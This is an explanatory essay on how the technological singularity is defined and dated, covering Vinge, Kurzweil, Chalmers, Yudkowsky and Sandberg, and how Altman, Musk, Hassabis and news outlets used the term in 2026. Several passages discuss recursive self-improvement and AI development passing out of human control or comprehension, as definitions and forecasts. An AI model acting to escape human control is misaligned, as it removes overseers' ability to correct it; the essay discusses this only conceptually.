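# How the technological singularity is defined, modelled and dated

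## What the word singularity means and which questions it mixes together

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period in which machines exceed human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict or control. Writers disagree about which of those parts is essential. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) notes many definitions, most of them compatible, that stress different aspects of similar phenomena. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, says that the term is used inconsistently and that people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) no longer use it much.

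In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). On a podcast released on 6 December, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek, 2026). The two statements conflict only if "singularity" refers to the same event in both. Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

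### Mathematics, black holes and horizons

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no defined value or stops behaving smoothly. A simple example is 1/x, which grows from 1 to 10 to 100 as x shrinks from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, and is undefined at zero. When a formula of this shape describes change over time, the quantity can reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed without the population becoming infinite.

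The infinity was a property of the formula. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the same view of equations for AI progress. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite; modellers typically expect their equation to stop matching reality before the critical date. He observes that futurists took over the word "singularity" for "various kinds of pivotal moment", which need not involve infinity.

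Physicists use the word for a breakdown of spacetime. A black hole, a region from which not even light can escape, typically has a singularity at its centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes the breakdown in terms of paths on which an object would run out of spacetime after a finite time, with no possible continuation. Many physicists conclude that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, fails at singularities.

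Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied this image to history in 1983. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) credits him with the first published statement that a technological singularity was inevitable. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will pass through a change as hard to see into as the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole (quoted in Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge described a point where "our models must be discarded". He compares the singularity to the failure of a theory, and the comparison would hold even if every curve stayed finite.

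The event horizon, which is distinct from the singularity, is the boundary of the black hole. Nothing that crosses it can return, and an observer outside receives no signal from within it. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, the horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre. Someone who falls through it notices nothing unusual. No local measurement can find the horizon, because its current position depends partly on what falls in later.

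Writers on AI use the event horizon as a metaphor for a point that nobody can see past, or one that nobody can turn back from. In June 2025, Altman declared that "we are past the event horizon". The metaphor is awkward for an announcement if one takes the physics seriously, because whether a society has passed a point of no return depends on what it could still do afterwards. Nobody could therefore confirm the claim by inspecting the AI systems of that month.

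### AGI, superintelligence, self-improvement, timelines and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, but a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, learn an unfamiliar game from its rulebook and remember both a month later would be much closer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it more exactly as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 (2025) 57 per cent.

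Both models are now old, but the unevenness of their scores still matters. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. When abilities are this uneven, the date on which machines pass people depends on whether one counts from the first ability in which they do so or the last.

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It would, for example, outdo leading mathematicians at mathematics, leading lawyers at law and leading engineers at design. AlphaZero falls well short because it is superhuman only at board games such as chess and Go. Vinge also distinguished the speed of a mind's thinking from its quality. He called a very fast human-like mind "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking.

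Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the feedback loop in which AI helps to build its own successors. Ord uses the term very broadly, for cases ranging from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes loops whose gains soon fizzle out. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms, fits this broad definition because some of those algorithms help to train its underlying language model, according to Klainerman. Sanders defines RSI more narrowly, as improvement without human input, and calls it hypothetical. People who agree on the facts about AlphaEvolve can therefore still disagree about whether RSI has begun. If the loop makes capability rise rapidly, the result is called an intelligence explosion, a phrase from a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good.

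A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive. For example, Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that passage lasts. If machines match people in 2030, the takeoff is fast if they are far ahead a month later and slow if that takes until 2050. The timeline to human-level AI is the same in both cases. A fast takeoff and recursive self-improvement can also each happen without the other. AISafety.info points out that ordinary work by human engineers might produce a sudden leap, and that self-improvement might start gradually.

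### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is then constant. Something that starts at 100 and doubles every year reaches 200 after one year, 400 after two and 102,400 after ten. The tenth year adds more than the previous nine combined, although the growth rate has not changed. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a fraction, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is about 23 years at 3 per cent growth and about 2.6 years at 30 per cent.

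A much-cited doubling time in AI research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR rates a software task by how long a human expert would take to complete it, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds about half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Six years at that pace amounts to a little over ten doublings, or more than a thousandfold increase. The scale is less reliable for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

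A METR employee used this doubling time as a forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At slightly fewer than two doublings a year, it would have reached somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The employee found a set of forecasts for software engineering much too conservative only a month after making them.

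An exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. It is finite at every date, and no date on it is special, because each doubling takes as long as the last. The percentage rate of super-exponential growth keeps rising, so it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it does not necessarily reach infinity at a definite date. Ord argues that whether it does depends on generation time, which is the time taken by one pass through the loop in which one AI system helps to produce the next. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples its input in two seconds, but its generation time is half as long.

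### Four questions under one word

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a definition that runs all of this together. AI reaches the human level, systems at that level develop AI that surpasses it, and from then on the development of AI is out of human control and hard to predict. Each step is a separate claim that could fail while the others held. Taken apart, they leave four questions:

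1. When do machines exceed people?
2. Do machines then improve themselves?
3. How fast does progress become?
4. Can people still predict or control what happens?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly distinguished three schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone who extends a smooth curve of progress to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which the strong event-horizon view denies. They also assume that the curve keeps its shape after machines take over research, whereas the strong intelligence-explosion view holds that progress would then be much faster.

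This section treats prediction and control as one question because most writers link them, though they too can be separated. Yudkowsky illustrates unpredictability with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves a person could predict only by playing at its level. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win, and can still unplug it. In his December remarks, Altman links the two more cautiously. He wants governments to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that people can still make good predictions, and he said that things people cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control".

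Two imagined cases give opposite answers to all four questions:

| Imagined case | Do machines exceed people? | Do they improve themselves? | Pace of progress | Can people predict and control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence works under licence, and the law keeps AI out of AI research | Yes | No | Steady | Yes |
| Systems weaker than human experts redesign their successors faster than anyone can follow | No | Yes | Rising every year | No |

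Vinge's 1993 essay does not settle which of these is a singularity. In one passage he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and in another he gives the same status to the "intellectual runaway". The licensed superintelligence is superhuman but involves no runaway, so it counts as a singularity under the first passage but not the second.

### How far AI had come by December 2026

By late 2026 AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) worked on it together. On 6 October the company released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts, including work on three more of the prize problems,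 one of which was the Riemann hypothesis. AI was also doing part of AI research. Ord's examples include writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

Klainerman and Altman hardly differ on whether machines can beat people at very hard intellectual tasks. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks that once counted as measures of intelligence, but he doubts that they can sustain their own improvement. He expects humans to supply the new ideas behind major advances in AI for the foreseeable future. Altman takes the prospect of full recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want limits on "how fast and how far" it may go.

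## Definitions in the founding texts and in academic work

To check a claim that the singularity has arrived, people need a definition that specifies what triggers the change, how it unfolds, and how they would know it had happened. The founding texts are much clearer about what triggers the singularity than about how to recognize it.

### Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it

The oldest of these texts is one sentence in a long obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who founded game theory and worked on early computers. He died in February 1957, and the obituary, *John von Neumann*, was written by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician. Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which together seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human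 affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

The trigger here is technology in general, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines. The process is acceleration, and the mark of the singularity is the end of human affairs as people know them. Ulam does not explain this end, but his previous sentence contains a hint, which is that von Neumann feared civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind".

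Ulam also writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its original formula holds, and a singularity is a point where the extension can fail. Ulam does not connect this phrase to his remark about a singularity, but together they make it plausible that von Neumann already had a limit on extrapolation in mind.

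### Vinge: minds greater than human

Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in 1993, but thought that von Neumann was still picturing ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. His trigger is the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he lists four routes to it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
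- large computer networks that "wake up", perhaps together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvements to the human brain.

Only the first of Vinge's routes is an AI project in the usual sense. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier route than pure AI, because it starts from minds that already work.

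Vinge describes a runaway process in which greater minds speed up progress, including the creation of still greater minds at shorter intervals. He compares this with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can test the results in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Minds that ran such tests at far higher speeds would be as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

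He argues that prediction fails because the gap is so large that models drawn from the human past would no longer fit. He says science fiction writers noticed this early because they try to work out in detail what technology will do, and had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". His deeper reason is that forecasters would lack the right concepts as well as the right data. Superhuman minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit a problem. Notions such as a separate self, and the ideas of good and evil that rest on it, would then fit badly.

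Vinge (2005) later put the point more mildly in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, describing what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable", which leaves room for some knowledge. He adds that nothing has to become infinite.

Vinge describes observable signs that the singularity is or is not approaching, but never gives one that would show it had happened. He expected it to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and in 2005 he allowed that if the transition took years, people might dispute when it began and ended. As the singularity approaches, automation should take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas should become commonplace sooner. If it is not coming, computer hardware should stop improving because people cannot automate the design work, and large software projects should fail.

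### Kurzweil: accelerating returns and the merger with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In its first chapter, available from The Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs*, he defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He traces the idea to von Neumann and takes the acceleration von Neumann described to be exponential, although Ulam's sentence does not specify a curve.

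Kurzweil attributes the singularity to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, not to a single invention. Under this law, each advance in a technology makes the next one easier, so progress speeds up. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. This would bring twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 rate by 2014, the same amount again in the following seven years, and about 20,000 years' worth over the whole century.

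Kurzweil's best evidence is the price of computing. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when his 2005 book appeared. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, in line with his doubling time of about sixteen months. His argument from cheaper computing to faster progress in general is much weaker. It relies on lists of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present.

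Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted such lists of milestones. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), he points out that people know more about recent times and find recent events more dramatic, which would make the gaps between milestones shrink even if progress were steady. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists from different sources show the same trend, but their compilers could share this bias because they all live in the present. Theodore Modis, who gathered many of the milestones, fitted them with an S-shaped curve that eventually slows down. Kurzweil replotted Modis's data and found a rate of change that doubles every decade.

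Kurzweil expects the process to end in a merger of people and machines. Computing devices in the brain would grow more powerful every year while the biological part stayed nearly fixed, so most human thinking would eventually be nonbiological. In 2005 he described this merger as the result of the period of rapid change, but in 2024 he made it the definition of the Singularity. People would connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power millions of times, and "this event is what I mean by the Singularity".

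Kurzweil suggests that the singularity will be marked by growth that looks vertical to people without enhancements, although it stays finite. This marker cannot work for an exponential curve, because the point where the curve seems to turn steep depends on the scale of the graph. In 2005 he saw the trends beginning to reach the "knee of the curve". In 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part had begun in the early 2020s.

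Kurzweil's 2005 book also gives a better criterion. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises it, the singularity arrives when the computing capacity produced in one year is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He expected this in the mid-2040s, and ruled out the early 2030s because he thought human intelligence would not yet have expanded enough. One could check the claim against factory output, given an estimate of how much computation a brain performs.

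Kurzweil is also less pessimistic than Vinge about predicting what lies beyond the singularity. He found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look past the event horizon. In his 2024 account, people can't understand what is happening at their present level of intelligence, but enhancement lets them keep up.

### Chalmers: the explosion as the core meaning

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the word into academic philosophy and narrowed its meaning. In *The Singularity* (2010), he distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. His core sense, which falls between these two, is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

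Chalmers treats a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he calls AI+, as the trigger for the singularity. The arrival of AI++, or superintelligence, marks it. He suggests that such a system would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. This comparison assumes that people, mice and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges the assumption and adopts it to get the argument started. GPT-5's uneven scores show how much it simplifies.

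Chalmers also separates intelligence from speed, so he does not count a machine as more intelligent if it thinks the same thoughts twice as fast. In one of his examples, each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The first successor takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. After ten generations the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, if intelligence has a scale on which such multiples make sense. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop the series before it reached infinity, but his core sense of "singularity" requires neither infinity nor increasing speed.

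### Why the strong forms of the three schools conflict

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in the accelerating change school, Vinge in the event horizon school, and Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school.

The modest claims of the three schools build on one another. Advances in technology speed up further advances, so technology changes faster than people expect from their own past. It will soon be able to improve on human intelligence, which makes the future different in kind. Because technology comes from intelligence, smarter minds can then design even smarter ones.

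The strong accelerating-change claim is that progress follows smooth curves, which people can use to date new technologies fairly precisely. The strong event-horizon claim is that the future after smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. The two claims conflict only when a forecaster extends a curve past the arrival of the first superhuman mind, as in the earlier example of a curve drawn to 2099. A forecaster can accept both by using a curve to date that arrival and declining to predict what follows. Vinge did roughly this in 1993, when he based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

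The strong intelligence-explosion claim contradicts both the claim that progress follows a predictable curve and the claim that the future is unpredictable once smarter-than-human intelligence arrives. Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, too fast for that curve. The intelligence-explosion claim also makes a definite prediction about that future, that intelligence will surge to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

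Kurzweil and Vinge disagree less than the strong claims suggest. Rough extrapolation can still be possible when the future is "less knowable" or lies beyond a horizon that is hard to see past.

Yudkowsky dismisses some other definitions because they lack premises and a conclusion. His example is an old definition from the Extropians, a futurist group, who described the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asks what would follow from reaching that point, other than that it meets the definition.

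### Sandberg's nine meanings and later academic definitions

Sandberg included the meaning that Yudkowsky rejected. His survey collects nine, with some of the writers who hold them:

| Meaning | What happens | Writers Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of better technology | Gary Flake |
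| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
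| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger gains and more instability, until a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down | Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any, who find it plausible |

Some of these definitions are close to opposites. The singularity comes when growth becomes extreme if it is defined as accelerating change, but when growth begins to slow if it is defined as an inflexion point. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire's study of the history of physics, in which the curve has its midpoint in 1925, so physics has already had its singularity under the inflexion-point definition.

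He then matches mathematical models to the meanings of "singularity" they could support. The simplest, which he calls linear takeover, involves no acceleration. If human ability stays at 100 on some scale while machine ability starts at 10 and rises by 5 every year, machines catch up after 18 years and keep improving at the same pace. People will see years of apparent stagnation and then a sudden leap if they notice differences in intelligence only near their own level. This model fits the emergence of superintelligence but not accelerating change.

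Most of the other models describe economies, populations or stocks of knowledge. According to Sandberg, their most solid lesson is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) calls the usefulness of predicting a singularity's date with them debatable. His 2009 survey also found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, so the meaning of "singularity" that Chalmers treated as central a year later was among the least developed mathematically.

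The overview chapter of the academic volume *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) returns to a broad definition. It describes the singularity as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. AI is one possible cause, along with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Eden Study, a website belonging to one of the editors, divides this into two different scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves until they are superintelligent. In the other, people enhance their own abilities, in what some contributors call a "biointelligence explosion", and become a posthuman race free of ageing and disease.

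*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) again limits the cause to AI, defining the singularity as AI-driven acceleration of technology that may transform the human condition. The paper argues that this acceleration depends on continual learning, the ability to add new knowledge without destroying the old, and that AI will struggle to expand knowledge without it. Ordinary neural networks lack this ability because training on a new task overwrites what they learned from earlier ones. The mathematical results of 2026 make that barrier look lower. The definition still holds because it is based on how much AI speeds up technology and requires no particular level of intelligence.

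Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* uses a much stricter definition with four conditions: an unprecedented break in human history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans as the trigger, a transition of at most about a decade, and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. A slow transition to superintelligence would not qualify, nor would one that followed a published plan.

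### Three hard cases

Three borderline cases show the differences between these definitions more clearly than their wording does. In the first, implants or gene editing give some people minds far beyond any that exist today, while AI on its own stays below the human level. In the second, a superhuman AI, like the licensed superintelligence described earlier, never improves itself or builds a successor. In the third, technology transforms life within a few years, although no mind exceeds the human level.

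| Definition | Enhanced human brains | Superhuman AI that never improves itself | Very fast change, no mind above the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | If it ends human affairs as we know them | If it ends human affairs as we know them | If it ends human affairs as we know them |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes if superhumanity is enough, no if a runaway is essential | No |
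| Kurzweil's opening definition, 2005 | If it is part of rapid, irreversible change | If it is part of rapid, irreversible change | Yes, if the change is irreversible |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Only through a merger with AI | No | No |
| Chalmers, core sense | Only if enhanced people create still smarter minds | No | No |
| Eden Study, two scenarios | Yes | No | No |
| *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* | No | Yes, if it speeds up technology enough | Yes, if AI drives the change |
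| Transpolitica | No | Yes, if the change is abrupt, brief and unforeseeable | No |

Chalmers's 2010 article describes generations of machines. His later *The Singularity: A Reply* refers instead to "intelligent systems", which can include people with enhanced brains. Enhancing a thousand people once would still not start a singularity in his sense. Those people would have to design better enhancements, and the next generation would have to do the same.

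It is also unclear where enhancement starts. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. If that combination counts as superhuman, the trigger he described had already occurred. Otherwise, his third route needs a threshold for how close the link between person and computer must be, and he gives none.

Writers who expect superhuman machines disagree about how to treat an AI that never improves itself. Kurzweil expects AI that passes a demanding Turing test, in which it must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation, to surpass the best humans in most fields. Yet he places the singularity years later, when people have merged with such systems. Chalmers's core sense of the term excludes an AI that never improves itself, even if it cures every disease and reorganises every government.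 This is awkward because most people use the word for an upheaval in human life. Vinge would doubt that AI could stay at that stage for long. He argued that every advance in automation brings such military and economic advantage that a legal ban merely lets somebody else get there first.

Very fast change, at least by historical standards, has happened before without superhuman minds. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, modelled the world economy as a series of growth modes in which output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, 909 years among farmers and 6.3 years in the industrial era. Sandberg notes that this means there have been several singularities in the phase-transition sense. A definition based on fast change alone must therefore either include the industrial revolution or specify how much faster the next change has to be.

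The phrase "no mind above the human level" is open to dispute. Vinge would call a human-like mind running a thousand times faster superhuman in his weak sense, but Chalmers would not call it more intelligent than a human. The phrase is also unclear for groups. When up to 10,000 AI agents work together on one mathematical problem, one can rate each agent or the whole group. Vinge's second route allows a network to become a single superhuman entity, and in his 2005 talk he called humanity as a whole "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If groups count in this way, minds above the level of any individual have existed for as long as humans have cooperated, and only a new kind of such mind could trigger a singularity.

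## How technology leaders and the press use the word

Technology leaders who announce the singularity seldom say which definition they mean. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the chief executives who use the word had defined it. That is slightly too harsh, because Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have both offered brief definitions. Readers have to infer what the others mean from what they think has already happened and what is still to come.

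### Altman: past the horizon, in the singularity, on the eve

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published on his personal blog on 10 June 2025, Altman followed his remark about the event horizon with "the takeoff has started". He did not explain what the horizon was. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's claim about self-improvement is weaker. He says that existing AI tools help researchers build better AI, and calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguishes it from an AI that updates its own code without any human help.

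Most of the essay is about how the change will feel to people living through it. Altman expects "wonders" to become routine, so that people amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a novel. He writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along an exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He is right about the curve, but it looks this way from every date, so its shape is not evidence that the singularity has begun.

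The essay also contains testable forecasts. Altman thought 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and the mathematical results of that autumn support this forecast. He thought robots that do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

Altman next spoke about the singularity on the podcast *Relentless*, in an episode released on 25 July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity" and "This is the moment." On 6 December the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz released an episode of its podcast, *The a16z Show*, in which Altman said that "the SF crowd is right" to think the singularity is about to begin. By "the SF crowd" he meant San Francisco's technology industry, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI CEO says humanity on 'eve of singularity'* (2026).

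The first and last of these statements fit the black hole image fairly well, since a falling object crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity. The July statement does not. Altman may think of the singularity as a long stretch without a sharp beginning, in which case "in" and "on the eve" are both loose descriptions of the same months. Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* supports this reading, because it reports him saying that technology is moving into the singularity gradually. In December he was also looking ahead to the next models, which he expected, given enough computing power, to invent things that nobody could have invented before, perhaps even space elevators or nanobots.

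### Musk: a period that has already begun

Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, had used the word months earlier. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, quotes him as declaring in early 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the ...". Pa Rock's Ramble (2026), a personal blog, dates the first statement to a post on X on 4 January.

A few days later he explained himself a little. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported on 7 January that he had told the *Moonshots* podcast, "The singularity is a point of no return, similar to an event horizon." According to the agency, he described an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence.

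That description is hard to reconcile with what he said later that month at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). If the singularity requires AI smarter than any human, Musk had announced it up to two years before he expected such AI to exist. His statements are consistent only if the singularity is a period that starts earlier, with the acceleration.

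His later posts suggest such a period. Fortune (2026) reported that on 31 January he responded to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, with "Just the very early stages of the singularity". In late July he wrote "We are in the Singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes his reason, that AI "is already superhuman at many things". This is a much lower bar than the one he set at Davos, and it depends on how many things count as "many", since chess computers were already superhuman at one thing in the 1990s.

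Electrek gives another reason to be cautious about Musk's dates. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when 2025 ended without it, he changed the date to 2026.

### Hassabis, Amodei and Kurzweil

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's I/O developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying that people would one day look back and see that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He has given the word two meanings. According to Bonifield's *Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?*, he had told Bloomberg a few months earlier that it was "another word for a full AGI arriving". He said then that "we're nowhere near that" and gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030. But a few hours after the keynote he told Semafor that, on his interpretation, the word "means the era that we're in".

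The "foothills" are the years before the singularity if the singularity means the arrival of AGI, but they are already part of it if it means the present era. Marcus calls the word "foothills" safer than the claims of Altman and Musk, and he is right, partly because nobody can say how long such a period lasts.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity". Axios reports that he prefers "the AI exponential". This phrase describes a pace of change without implying that AI has crossed a threshold, because no date on an exponential curve is special.

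Kurzweil still uses "singularity" to mean a merger of people with AI. On 24 September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported, in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, that he said people and AI will combine in less than two decades and human intelligence could grow as much as a millionfold. But in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, a BBC Science Focus interview about his 2024 book, he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI". It is unclear how these two descriptions fit together. In his book, people who merge with AI keep up with events, so the loss of control might apply only to those who decline to merge.

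### What news organisations tell their readers

When the speakers leave the word undefined, reporters have to define it for them. ABC News wrote in July that Altman was claiming AI had reached a threshold "in which the technology can improve itself", with rapid progress that might prove difficult to control. None of the podcast remarks ABC quotes mentions self-improvement. In December Sanders, writing for Newsweek, described a turning point where AI "advances so rapidly that it transcends human control and comprehension". Al Jazeera's definition is stricter than either, requiring AI both to surpass human intelligence and to become able to enhance itself.

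In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) defines the singularity as the point where AI drives change faster than people can follow.

| Definition in | Self-improvement | Superhuman intelligence | Loss of control | Loss of understanding or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, July | Required | Not mentioned | Possible result | Not mentioned |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez, July | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
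| Al Jazeera, July | Required | Required | Expected result | Possible result |
| Axios, August | Required | Not mentioned | Possible result | Possible result |
| Sanders, December | Not required | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| The Express Tribune, December | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Enough on its own | Enough on its own |
| Stanciuc, December | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |

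The ABC News article in July and the Newsweek article in December use "singularity" for different events. The first means AI beginning to improve itself, and the second means AI escaping human control and comprehension. AI could have done the first by July without having done the second by December, so both headlines could be true, even though together they give the impression that Altman had taken back his claim.

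Small differences in wording also matter. Sanders requires AI to transcend control *and* comprehension. The Express Tribune's version, in which technology outpaces control *or* understanding, is much easier to meet. Al Jazeera is inconsistent within one article, where the subheading includes difficulty of control in the definition but a later paragraph treats it as something theorists expect to follow.

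Marcus considered several of these meanings and rejected the claim under each. People can still switch AI off, they have not merged with it, and by his count AI could do at most two of ten demanding tasks from a bet he had made about AGI. He made that count soon after the July podcast, before the autumn's mathematical results, so it may be out of date. He also pointed to employers who had cut staff because of AI and then hired people again. Axios notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. Hiring figures would therefore be slow to reflect one, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

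### Frozen weights and successive generations

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter dispute the claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (31 July 2026). They argue that today's AI cannot make itself smarter, and self-improvement is the most specific part of ABC's definition. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights are then frozen. A model can therefore work on a problem for days and be unchanged when it finishes.

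To get a smarter model, people need another training run, with new data they have selected, tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter accept that models help by generating training data, adjusting prompts and writing the software that surrounds a model. But people start each round of training or engineering, and a model pursues only goals that somebody gives it.

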